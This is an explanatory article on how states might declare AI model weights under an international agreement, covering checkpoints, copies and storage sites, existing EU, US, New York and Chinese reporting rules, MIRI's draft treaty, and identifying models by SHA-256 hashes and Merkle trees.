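# Declaring AI model weights: registries of models, copies and storage sites

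## Model weights and what it would mean to declare them

Model weights, which engineers also call parameters, are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) system learns in training. Together with the code that runs them, they make up a working AI model. In a weights declaration, a state would formally tell other states or an international body which trained models it holds, how many copies exist and where they are. Governments have exchanged similar declarations about missiles and nuclear material for decades. As of the end of 2026, no treaty requires one for AI models.

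### From training run to running model

A large language model converts a user's text into a list of numbers, then combines them with its weights through many layers of multiplication and addition to calculate a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. The code for this is short and mostly standard, and nearly everything that makes one model better than another is in the weights.

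The size of a model's weights on disk is the number of parameters times the bytes each one takes up. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, a common format, its weights take up 810 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Some openly published models have since passed a trillion parameters, or two terabytes at the same precision. The companies behind the leading closed models generally keep their parameter counts secret.

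Developers begin training with random weights. They run text through the model, compare its prediction with the word that followed, and shift the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. They repeat this over trillions of words on thousands of accelerators, chips that can do many multiplications at once. Chips fail during a run of several months, so the training software periodically saves its state as a checkpoint. A full checkpoint is larger than the finished weights because the software keeps extra numbers for each parameter. In one common arrangement, these are a more precise version of the weight and two running averages, 12 bytes in all. For a model of Llama's size, that makes about 4.9 terabytes, and one run can leave many such files.

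Checkpoints complicate a declaration. The last few saved in a training run may be almost as capable as the final model, so if an agreement covered only "finished" models, a developer could leave a run formally unfinished and use its latest checkpoint. Covered weights (those that an agreement requires states to declare) would therefore have to include every checkpoint past the agreed threshold. The number of entries in a declaration would then depend partly on how often the training software saves a checkpoint.

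Developers often keep changing a model after the main training run. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make it follow instructions or write better code. This may change every weight or produce a small add-on file that works only with the original. In quantisation, they store each weight with fewer bits. Llama 3.1 405B shrinks to 405 gigabytes at one byte per parameter and to a little over 200 at half a byte, usually with a modest loss of quality. A model produced by either process is a derivative.

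Inference is the use of a trained model to answer requests. The operator loads the weights from disk into the memory of a group of accelerators, and this loaded copy is called an inference replica. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so Llama 3.1 405B, at 810 gigabytes, needs at least six chips, and operators would normally use a server of eight. A service with many users runs many replicas at once. The replicas are lost when the power goes off, but the persistent copy remains because it is stored on a disk or tape that holds data without power.

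### What a state would declare

A useful declaration would identify each model and give the number of copies, the sites where they are stored and any changes since the last report. A state would make its first full statement, the baseline declaration, when the agreement takes effect. The registry consists of this baseline and later updates. The entry below is invented, as are State A and the model Heron-2.

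| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Declaring state and date | State A, 31 March |
| Model | Heron-2, registry number A-017 |
| Hash of the weights | 7c1e…b94d (shortened) |
| Size | 1 trillion parameters at 2 bytes each, 2,000 gigabytes |
| Lineage | New training run, no parent model |
| Persistent copies | 4: two at Site 1, one at Site 2, one at Site 3 |
| Inference replicas | Up to 600, all at Site 2 |
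| Sites | Site 1, developer's data centre; Site 2, commercial cloud; Site 3, backup vault |
| Changes since last report | 3 March: one persistent copy added at Site 3. 20 March: new entry A-018, Heron-2 at 1 byte per parameter |

The hash is a short value that anyone with the file can compute. In practice, changing a single bit of the file changes the hash completely, so the hash, unlike the name "Heron-2", ties the entry to one exact set of numbers. A storage site is a declared place, with stated boundaries, where covered weights are kept or run. For a derivative such as A-018, the lineage record would show which model it came from and how it was derived.

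Even this short entry lets a rival estimate how much computing power State A can use to run its best model. One replica of Heron-2 needs 15 H200 chips for the weights alone, which in practice means two servers of eight chips each, so 600 replicas imply about 9,600 chips at Site 2. The brief *Verification of Frontier AI*, by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of independent scientists, describes this problem as a trade-off between transparency and security, because disclosing basic facts such as location or computing capacity can reveal others of strategic value.

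Models with published weights fit the form badly. Anyone could download Llama 3.1 405B after Meta published it, and no government can count the copies on its territory. A state could still enter the model's identity and publication date, but a figure for copies would be a guess. The form works for weights that their owners keep closed, but an agreement would need a separate rule for published weights.

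### Declaration and verification

State A can write anything in the entry for Heron-2, so other states need verification to decide whether to believe it. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, defines verification as any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance with an agreement. In what the paper calls cooperative verification, one state (the Prover) tries to show that it is keeping to the agreement, and another (the Verifier) draws conclusions from all the information it has. If State A is the Prover, its entry for Heron-2 gives the Verifier specific claims to test.

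A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves out nothing that belongs in it. Both terms come from nuclear safeguards, where the International Atomic Energy Agency applies them to states' reports about their nuclear material. If inspectors visit Site 3 and find no copy of Heron-2 in the vault, or a file with a different hash, State A's declaration is incorrect. If all four listed copies are in place and genuine but a fifth is on a drive in a ministry, the declaration is incomplete. By entering "4", State A claims both that these copies exist and that there are no others. Inspectors could test the first claim by visiting three sites, but for the second they would need some reason for confidence about every other drive under State A's control.

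In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the checking of AI rules in much the same way. States would have to verify that declared (self-reported) uses of computing power comply with the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses in either known or hidden data centres. They consider large-scale computing, with thousands of AI chips running for several months, and conclude that states could eventually verify it by several largely independent methods. Their conclusion does not extend to the drive in the ministry, because a file at rest uses no chips and a scheme that accounts for chips could miss it even if it worked perfectly.

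### Why weights are harder to declare than missiles or uranium

A missile is large, is built in a factory and has to be kept somewhere. Harack and colleagues write that new ways of verifying missiles late in the Cold War widened the range of realistic agreements and eventually helped bring about the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. Uranium is easier to hide, but it has mass and gives off radiation. Most importantly, nobody can duplicate it, and nuclear accounting depends on that. If 20 kilograms leave a plant, the plant's stock falls by 20 kilograms, and an inspector can weigh what remains and compare it with the plant's records.

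This bookkeeping doesn't work for weights, because copying them leaves the original in place. If an engineer copies Heron-2 from Site 1 to another building, an inspector who later counts the files at Site 1 will find that they still match the records. The copy is exact, costs no more than the drive that stores it, and takes less than half an hour over a connection of 10 gigabits per second.

A stored copy also leaves no physical trace that distinguishes it from other data. A drive holding Heron-2 looks and weighs the same as a drive full of films, and good encryption makes its contents look like random noise. Most proposals for checking AI agreements therefore start with the chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board argues that computing hardware can be controlled and restricted because it is physical, while data and algorithms are easy to copy and share. Weights are like data in this respect.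 The contrast is smaller once somebody runs the model at scale, because 600 replicas of Heron-2 need a building, a power supply and thousands of purchased chips.

A state can also alter weights in seconds. If State A adds a tiny amount to a single weight in Heron-2, the model will very likely behave as before, but its hash will no longer match the registry. An inspector could still recognise a missile that had been repainted, but one who relied on the hash alone would take the edited file for something unknown.

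These difficulties mostly affect the completeness of a declaration. Its correctness may be easier to check for weights than for weapons, because a matching hash shows, for all practical purposes, that a file is bit-for-bit identical to the declared one, which is stronger proof than a serial number on a missile casing provides.

### Why some would still declare them

One argument for declaring weights is that anyone who obtains them can use the trained model without repeating the training. Training a frontier model takes thousands of accelerators and months of work, whereas a single server can run a copy of Llama 3.1 405B. An agreement that covered only new training runs would miss every model that already existed when it took effect, and any that a state stole afterwards. A baseline declaration would at least record the existing models.

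A declaration would also change what counts as a breach. If a state left a copy of Heron-2 in a ministry off its declaration, the omission would itself be a violation, however the copy was discovered. Without a declaration, other states would have to show that the copy's owner meant to do something forbidden with it. Similarly, Baker and colleagues write that when a state refuses to cooperate with an inspection, other parties could presume a substantive violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or the agreement could define the refusal as a procedural violation.

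The UN Scientific Advisory Board expects sophisticated checks built into chips to take a few years to develop and install widely. It thinks an incremental approach would have to begin with other techniques, including self-reporting. However, self-reporting does not replace outside oversight.

One objection to a registry is that honest states will disclose their best models while dishonest states leave theirs out, so it would burden the honest ones. This objection holds if nobody can check the registry, but it weakens with every method that makes omissions riskier. The weights may also lose their value over time. Harack and colleagues assume, as a pessimistic case, that better algorithms may drastically raise what a given amount of computing power can achieve. If that happens, a state could cheaply train a match for Heron-2 a few years later and would have little need to hide an old copy.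 Declaring weights is therefore most useful while training stays expensive, and any threshold for what to declare would need regular revision.

### The diplomatic position at the end of 2026

The nearest thing to a negotiation is the dialogue between the United States and China. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng chaired its first round in September 2026, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Later that month both governments announced that they would "exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes their official texts side by side. The quoted passages do not commit either government to telling the other which models exist or where they are. They also do not specify which incidents would justify using the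 channel or what information each side would pass on, as the Greek outlet InfoCom pointed out in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published before the November meetings by the Chinese commentary account 玉渊谭天, listed what the two sides still had to settle about incident reports: which events to report, how quickly, what to share, and what should follow if a government stayed silent. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported in *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. They would then be sharing information about procedures, and neither would learn what the other possesses.

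Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that month. Trump told reporters afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) gives no details of their content or timing. Bessent said there was also an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions. No written statement from the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments had set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網.

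An incident channel could involve weights in one case, the theft of a model. Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, gave that as his first example when he asked in The Straits Times whether the agreed text would define an "incident". A government that reported such a theft would have to tell the other government which model was stolen, and so disclose at least the identity line of a registry entry. Any broader disclosure looks distant. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, said in the same paper that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

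Even the modest version depends on domestic rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. The same would hold for weights, since the companies usually have the files and know how many copies they have made.

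## What existing rules and treaty proposals ask to be recorded

Companies and governments already keep several kinds of registry, though few contain anything about weights. A developer's internal inventory shows where the company keeps its own files, so that its security staff can protect them. A regulator's register holds what companies must tell a government, usually in confidence. Anyone can read a public catalogue, such as the website Hugging Face, which hosts published models and displays a hash beside each large file. A weights agreement would need a declaration between states, in which one government reports to others.

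A fact can easily be in one of these records and missing from the next. For example, Heron-2's developer may know exactly how many copies it has made without State A's government knowing, and the government may know the number without State A's rivals knowing it.

### The inventory of copies in the EU Code

The most detailed existing rule about copies of weights is in the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted this voluntary code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025 as one way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies only to the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers. In a statement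 in the chapter, the experts who led the drafting say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to it.

Appendix 4.2 of the chapter covers the protection of "unreleased model parameters". Companies have to account for every stored copy on every device by keeping "a secure internal registry of all devices and locations where model parameters are stored". Other items in the appendix help keep that registry accurate. Companies should control access to each device that stores weights and set up alerts for any copying of weights to devices they do not manage. They should also encrypt stored weights and decrypt them only into memory that loses its contents without power.

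"Unreleased" refers to the weights, so a company that sells access to a model over the internet but keeps the weights private must still account for its copies. The duty ends when the company publishes the weights for download or securely deletes them. It also lapses for any model that is less capable than another model with published weights, presumably because a thief could download the better one. If another company published something stronger than Heron-2, Heron-2's developer could stop tracking its copies. This exemption makes sense in a rule against theft, but in a treaty it would let a third party remove entries from the registry by publishing a stronger model, and states could argue about which model was stronger.

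The company keeps the registry and sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report describes the company's security measures, among other things. The company submits it by the time it puts a model on the market and, for its most capable models, generally updates it at least every six months. The AI Office would learn from the report that a registry exists, but not what it contains. A company may do without a registry if it can account for its copies by other means and justifies this in the report. It may also redact the report where national security laws require it to, so a government that treats the location of weights as secret could keep that location from the AI Office.

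An inventory of this kind could still be the best source for a baseline declaration. A company that fears theft has its own reason to keep an accurate list of where its weights are. That reason would weaken if the list went to a rival government, and the company might then prepare a shorter version to hand over. Inspectors could make this harder by comparing the declaration with the company's logs from before the agreement, since a company that cheated would have to falsify both.

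The larger gap is that only those who have signed a code have to keep an inventory. If the developer gave a ministry a drive with Heron-2 on it, the developer's inventory might record the handover. But the ministry would not have to record any copies it made, because it has not signed a code.

### What the Commission can demand

The Code's Model Documentation Form also covers general-purpose models below the most advanced tier, except some open-source ones. One field is for evidence of the model's authenticity, where available. This can be a secure hash if the developer distributes the files, or the service's web address if it does not. A closed model such as Heron-2 could therefore have a web address in the field where a treaty would need a hash. The address identifies only the service, and the operator can quickly replace the model behind it.

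A developer that made its model by modifying another general-purpose model also enters the original's name and version. This is a basic record of lineage, though it doesn't include a hash of the original. When a company modifies a model so heavily that EU guidelines treat it as the provider of a new one, its documentation has to cover only the modification.

Developers complete this documentation when they put a model on the market and keep earlier versions until ten years after that date. The AI Office sees it only on request. Under the European Commission's *Transparency Chapter*, each request must state its legal basis and purpose and can cover only the items the AI Office strictly needs at the time.

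The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand a developer's documentation and any additional information it needs to check compliance, and it can evaluate a model itself. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. "Additional information" could plausibly include the registry of copies if the Commission doubted that a developer was protecting its weights. The Commission would then be asking one developer for a stated reason, whereas a treaty would need regular reports from every developer.

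Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the Code by April 2026, according to the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). xAI had signed only the safety chapter, which contains the rule on copies. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list. The AI Act binds companies that sell in the EU whether or not they sign the Code, but those that haven't signed have to show compliance another way.

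Most of the large signatories are American, so a foreign regulator already receives some information about American models. The companies file it confidentially, and the US government does not itself declare which models exist.

### The American reporting order of 2023

For almost fifteen months, the United States had a federal policy that came closer to a declaration of weights. Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, directed the Department of Commerce to require reports from companies developing the most powerful models. For most purposes, these were models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The companies were to report who owned the weights, who possessed them and how they protected the weights.

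Ownership and possession can differ, since a developer may own Heron-2 while a cloud company possesses the files at Site 2. The answers would therefore have identified a model's holders, which the EU form does not. However, the order did not mention hashes or a count of copies. Under a separate paragraph, owners of very large computing clusters were to report each cluster's existence, location and total computing power. These reports would not necessarily have shown where model files were stored.

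In January 2024, the White House said that Commerce had used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to compel developers to report, and it highlighted their safety test results. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security then ran a pilot survey. In September 2024 it proposed a permanent rule with quarterly notifications, which would again cover the possession of weights, among other subjects. The bureau had not adopted the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The government has not published the companies' answers, so outsiders cannot tell whether they amounted to an inventory.

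### Registers of companies and services

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations that are developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, wherever the developer has its headquarters. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million have to register (National Law Review, *New York RAISE Act*). The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

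New York's registration describes the company. Under the section of the statute reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a developer gives its names, its main address and its offices in the state, its principal owners and three contacts. The state then publishes a list of the developers that have filed. A company that does not file risks a civil penalty of $1,000 a day.

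Developers have to renew the statement every two years, or sooner if something material changes or a frontier model gets a new owner. They would therefore have to tell New York about the sale of a model, but not about a new copy. The responsible office can decide what else the statement must contain, so it could probably require hashes or storage sites without a new law.

Other duties under the Act relate more directly to the weights. Infobae reports that large developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they protect unreleased weights. Every three months, they must also send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. This applies to unreleased models, which most registers don't cover.

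China registers AI services. Since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. The filing procedure dates from 2022 and covers the provider's name, the form of the service, the field it serves, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment.

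China's regulator publishes lists of the services that have filed. An app built on someone else's filed model has to display that model's name and filing number, so users can see which model it uses. But the rules exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a laboratory there could hold its strongest model for years without filing anything.

In neither system would the registration change if Heron-2's developer made fifty more copies.

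### A design for a national registry

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that each national government keep a central database of frontier models. Developers would register a model before deploying it, then confirm or correct the entry twice a year. Companies that used a frontier model would have to check that it was registered, and developers that failed to register would be fined a percentage of turnover. To keep the burden low, the proposal leaves out licensing and lets developers maintain entries for only the most capable models in each family.

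The proposal's summary lists eleven kinds of information, including the model's size in parameters, the computing power and data used in training, an outline of the architecture, evaluation results and a description of the security around key components. The list does not include a hash, the number of copies or where they are stored.

McKernon and colleagues discuss two American registers that record different things. The Food and Drug Administration's database of medical devices identifies each product by name, model and version. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers dangerous pathogens and toxins, organisations register which agents they handle and who has access to them, and inspectors confirm the information. The proposed AI registry resembles the device database, because one entry describes a model however many copies exist. A weights declaration would have to resemble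 the pathogen register, because other states want to know who holds what. Pathogens are also a closer comparison than uranium in one respect, because a small sample is easy to multiply.

The proposal would also leave out many of the models that matter most to a treaty. McKernon and colleagues would set the threshold above the models already deployed when they wrote, so the registry would begin empty. Models used only internally by their developers would not enter it either.

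The twice-yearly confirmation would be worth copying. If State A had to confirm every six months that its entry for Heron-2 was still accurate, and inspectors later found an old undeclared copy, State A would have made several false statements. It would then be harder for State A to blame the omission on one forgotten update.

### MIRI's draft treaty and the case for chips first

A draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, includes a declaration between states. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, with an international Coalition Technical Body to receive reports. It cites as a precedent the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose parties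 provided inventories of their capital ships and promised to notify each other when they replaced one.

MIRI's draft would require an inventory of chips. Within 120 days, each state would move every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared facilities. It would also submit a register of the chips' location, type and quantity, with serial numbers where available. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Advance notice is practical for chips because someone has to transport them. If the same rule applied to weights, State A would have had to announce by 17 February the backup copy it made at Site 3 on 3 March.

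Under the draft's training rules, a state would have to report any training run above 10²² FLOP before it started, and runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. For runs between these limits, the state would have to give the Technical Body model checkpoints on request, including the final weights. The Technical Body could then hold complete copies of some new models, not just hashes. But the chip register does not list the weights that states already possess.

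Scher and colleagues give several reasons for starting with chips. Only a few companies can make the specialised chips that frontier training needs. A data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide, and intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000, although clusters below 100 may be very difficult to find. By contrast, developers had already openly released the weights of many of the 50 to 100 models that had taken more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train by mid-2025, so the draft does not try to stop people from using them.

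It does limit further training of existing models, to 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the limit for new models. With approval, State A could legally spend 5 × 10²³ FLOP on training a new model from random weights, but the same run would be illegal if it started from Heron-2. Inspectors would see the training code in advance, but they would also need to recognise the weights that State A loaded at the start. A registry of existing models would give them something to compare those weights with.

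A state could also hide a copy of a model below the chip threshold. The draft measures a cluster by operations per second, and Nvidia's H200 is about as fast as the H100 but has more memory. Sixteen H200s are enough for one replica of Heron-2 and would not exceed the limit, so State A could run its best model without declaring the hardware. A single replica could not serve millions of users, but it might be enough for an intelligence agency.

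This gap follows from the draft's purpose, which is to prevent the training of more dangerous models. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer if people used them. They also write that once a trained model could cause a catastrophe when used, governments would have to control its use as well as new training. Their argument for putting chips first therefore weakens as more capable models are built before an agreement takes effect.

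### Which fields reach another state

None of these instruments would require one government to tell another a model's hash or how many copies of the model exist. Only MIRI's draft would have governments declare sites, and it covers the sites where chips are located.

| Instrument | Recipient | Identity | Hash | Copies | Sites | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, internal registry | None; stays with the company | Not specified | Not specified | All stored copies | Devices and locations | Until publication or secure deletion |
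| EU Code, Model Documentation Form | AI Office, on request | Model, version and parent model | Where available | No | No | When relevant information changes |
| Executive Order 14110, revoked | US Department of Commerce | Models, owners and holders | No | No count | Large computing clusters | Ongoing; quarterly in the proposed rule |
| New York RAISE Act registration | State regulator | Developer only | No | No | Company offices | Every two years, or on a sale or material change |
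| China's filing system, published lists | Chinese regulator and the public | Service and provider | No | No | No | As new services file |
| McKernon and colleagues, proposal | National government | Developer and model | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Twice a year |
| MIRI draft, chip register and training reports | International body | New training runs above 10²² FLOP | No | No | Chip facilities | Chips every 90 days |
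| **Sent by one government to others** | | **New training runs, in MIRI's draft** | **None** | **None** | **Chips only, in MIRI's draft** | **Chips only, in MIRI's draft** |

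## Identifying a model by a cryptographic hash

The hash in Heron-2's registry entry comes from a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length. The same file gives the same value on every computer. Because the procedure also needs no secret key, an inspector and the inspected state can each compute the hash and compare their results.

SHA-256 is the most common choice. Its output is 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f). The function cuts a file into blocks of 64 bytes and mixes them one after another into a running value. Each block goes through 64 steps of addition, bit rotation and logical operations. The running value after the last block is the hash.

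A text file that contains only the word "hello" is five bytes long. Replacing the "h" with "H" changes a single bit, since computers store the two letters as 01101000 and 01001000. CodeKit's *Understanding SHA-256 Hash*, a tutorial for programmers, gives both results:

| File | SHA-256 hash |
|---|---|
| hello | 2cf24dba5fb0a30e26e83b2ac5b9e29e1b161e5c1fa7425e73043362938b9824 |
| Hello | 185f8db32271fe25f561a6fc938b2e264306ec304eda518007d1764826381969 |

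The two files' hashes differ in 125 of their 256 bits, about as many as two random values would, so nobody could tell from the hashes that the files were almost the same.

### How hard SHA-256 is to break

There are far more possible files than hashes, so some files must have the same hash. A hash can identify a file only if nobody can find such files. *Hash Functions*, a reference page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists three properties that an approved function should have. The last column of the table below gives the work needed to defeat each property, measured in evaluations of the function.

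| Property | What nobody should be able to do | What a cheat could do otherwise | Work for SHA-256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preimage resistance | Find a file that has a given hash | Make up a file to fit a registry entry without having the original | 2²⁵⁶ |
| Second-preimage resistance | Start from one file and find a different one with the same hash | Declare Heron-2 honestly and replace it later | About 2²²¹ for a 2-terabyte file |
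| Collision resistance | Find any two files with the same hash | Prepare two models in advance, declare one and use the other | 2¹²⁸ |

Finding a preimage of an n-bit hash by trying random inputs takes about 2ⁿ evaluations, but finding a collision takes only about the square root of that number, as Philippe, Glaser and Felten explain in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2018), a proposal for nuclear declarations. Collisions are easier to find because any two files with the same hash will do. For a 256-bit hash, 2¹²⁸ files give a good chance of a match because they form about 2²⁵⁵ pairs.

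The figure of 2²²¹ comes from NIST's formula for long files. SHA-256 produces a running value after each 64-byte block, and an attacker can try to match any of these values. Heron-2 has about 31 billion blocks, or roughly 2³⁵, which reduces the work from 2²⁵⁶ to 2²²¹.

Collision resistance matters most in a treaty because the state that files the declaration may also control the model. That state could choose both files, whereas an outsider would have to match a hash that someone else had chosen. Finding a collision would still take about 2¹²⁸ hash computations. A billion machines that each computed a billion hashes per second would need more than ten trillion years.

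Cryptographers measure their progress against SHA-256 by attacking versions with fewer than the full 64 steps, and none of the attacks described here threatens the full function. Wain's preprint *Practical Preimages for 19- and 20-Step SHA-256 with Standard Padding* (2026) reports finding files that match prescribed hashes in a 20-step version, in about 191 hours on one ten-core computer. The furthest theoretical attack in Wain's survey reaches 47 steps and would take about three-quarters of the work of trying files at random. For collisions, where an attacker finds two files with the same hash, *SHA-256 Collision Attack with Programmatic SAT* (2024) gives the record as 31 steps, or 39 if the attacker may also choose the function's starting value.

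A registry may have to last for decades, and its hash function could be broken in that time, as the older function SHA-1 was. Researchers described a way to find SHA-1 collisions in at most 2⁶⁹ evaluations, and others produced one in 2017. Git, the version-control program most programmers use, had treated files as identical if their SHA-1 hashes matched. CS 161's *Cryptographic Hashes*, a textbook from the University of California, Berkeley, notes that this worked until someone discovered how to make collisions. A registry of weights would rely on hashes in the same way.

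There would probably be some warning before a hash function was broken. NIST deprecated SHA-1 in 2011, six years before the collision, and NIST (2022) set the end of 2030 as the date for finishing the move to newer functions. Philippe and colleagues suggest that states could renew their declarations with a stronger function if doubts arose. For weights, someone would have to read every model again to compute its new hash, which would be impossible for any model its owner had deleted.

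The parties might also distrust each other's hash functions. The US National Security Agency designed SHA-256, while China has its own standard, SM3. Philippe and colleagues propose combining two functions so that the result is secure if either one is. The simplest way would be to record both hashes, since a cheat would then need two different files whose hashes matched under both functions.

Publishing a hash doesn't expose the weights, because 32 bytes cannot contain 2 terabytes of information. But it lets anyone who has a file check whether it matches the declared model. A thief could use the registry to confirm that he had stolen the real Heron-2, unless the registry held cryptographic commitments instead, which hide a value until its owner reveals it.

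### Hashing a model that fills many files

Large models are rarely stored in one file. Heron-2 might consist of 400 files of 5 gigabytes each, plus small files with settings and the vocabulary of pieces into which the model divides text. The large files contain tensors, which are named arrays of numbers such as the weights for one operation in one layer. If someone saves "hello" as two files, "hel" and "lo", the hash of each file is unrelated to the hash of "hello". An agreement therefore has to specify exactly what data goes into the hash function and in what order.

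In model signing, a publisher hashes its model and signs the result with a private key, so that customers can check who published the model and that nobody has altered it since. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format from the Open Source Security Foundation. The format has a manifest, which lists every file with its hash, and one signature that covers the whole list. The signature is in a separate file, so the publisher can sign a model without modifying it.

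*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends this format. It suggests one hash for a small model, a hash per file for a larger one, and hashes of portions of files for the very largest. The publisher then puts the manifest into a standard form and can hash it to produce a root hash, a single value for the entire model that could fill the hash field in Heron-2's registry entry. Nvidia has signed every model in its NGC catalogue in this format since March 2025, so the method already works on an industrial scale.

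The format lets users choose how to divide a model for hashing. Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing* documents software that computes one SHA-256 hash per file by default but can also hash 1-gigabyte pieces. Heron-2 would have about 400 entries if hashed by file and 2,000 if hashed by piece, so the two root hashes would differ even though the files were identical. According to the documentation, users should sign and verify with the same hashing configuration.

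Users can also tell the software to ignore certain files. This makes sense for a file of instructions, because correcting a typing error there shouldn't give the model a new identity. Under a treaty, though, State A could put some of the weights in an ignored file and then change them without changing the hash. The agreement itself would therefore have to set the list of ignored files, and it should also name the hash function. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from the coalition behind a labelling standard for digital images, recommends similar manifests, but one of its sample records still specifies SHA-1 for a file of parameters.

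These formats protect honest publishers and their customers from a third party who tampers with the files. A signature would add less in a treaty, where the publisher may be the one cheating. It would prove that State A vouched for a certain hash, which State A's declaration already proves.

### Hashing the tensors instead of the files

A file manifest describes the packaging along with the weights, so repacking the same weights produces a new root hash. A registry would do better to hash the tensors than the files. It could sort the tensors by name, write out each one's name, shape, number format and values, and hash the result. Anyone who followed the same steps would get the same hash, however the developer had divided the weights among files.

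Each of these items has a purpose:

- The name fixes where the numbers belong. Many layers have tensors of the same size, and swapping two of them produces a different model.
- The shape is necessary because twelve numbers could form a grid of three rows by four or of two by six.
- The number format determines what the bytes mean. The two bytes 3F80 stand for 1 in bfloat16, a common format for weights, and for 1.875 in float16, another two-byte format.

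Different versions of a model can also use different names for the same tensors, as Meta's original files for Llama 3.1 and the version for Hugging Face's software do. The parties would need to agree on a list of names for each model, or on a table for translating between naming schemes.

The signing software does not yet hash individual tensors, although its documentation mentions this as a possible future feature. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) comes closer to what a registry needs. It proposes hashing all the tensors "in canonical order" or, for a large model, hashing each layer and combining the results, but it does not define the order. It was also one person's draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, and had an expiry date of 2 October 2026.

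### A Merkle tree for two terabytes

If the whole model has a single hash, an inspector has to read all of it to check any part. A Merkle tree avoids this. Suppose State A cuts a small model into four blocks and hashes each one. It then joins the hashes of blocks 1 and 2 and hashes the pair, and does the same for blocks 3 and 4. Finally, it hashes these two results together to get the root of the tree, which changes if any block changes.

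To prove that block 3 belongs to the model, State A gives the inspector the block, the hash of block 4 and the combined hash of blocks 1 and 2. The inspector hashes block 3, combines the result with the hash of block 4 and then with the combined hash of blocks 1 and 2, and compares the final hash with the root in the registry. The inspector never sees the other three blocks. If the model had eight blocks instead of four, the proof would need only one more hash.

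Heron-2's weights take up 2 terabytes (2 × 10¹² bytes). A block of 4 MiB is 4,194,304 bytes, so the model fills about 477,000 blocks. This is more than 2¹⁸ (262,144) but less than 2¹⁹ (524,288), so the tree is 19 levels deep. A proof for one block needs at most 19 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 608 bytes. A complete list of the block hashes would be about 15 megabytes.

The designers of a tree must also mark the hashes of blocks differently from the hashes of pairs. Otherwise someone could pass off two joined hashes as a block of weights. Established designs, such as the one browsers rely on for public logs of website certificates, already do this.

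The tree makes spot checks possible, which can expose a substituted model but are unlikely to catch a small edit. An inspector could choose 100 blocks at random and ask State A to produce them with their proofs, about 420 megabytes in all. If State A had replaced a tenth of the model, the chance that all 100 blocks would pass is about 3 in 100,000. If it had changed only one block, the sample would miss the change 99.98 per cent of the time.

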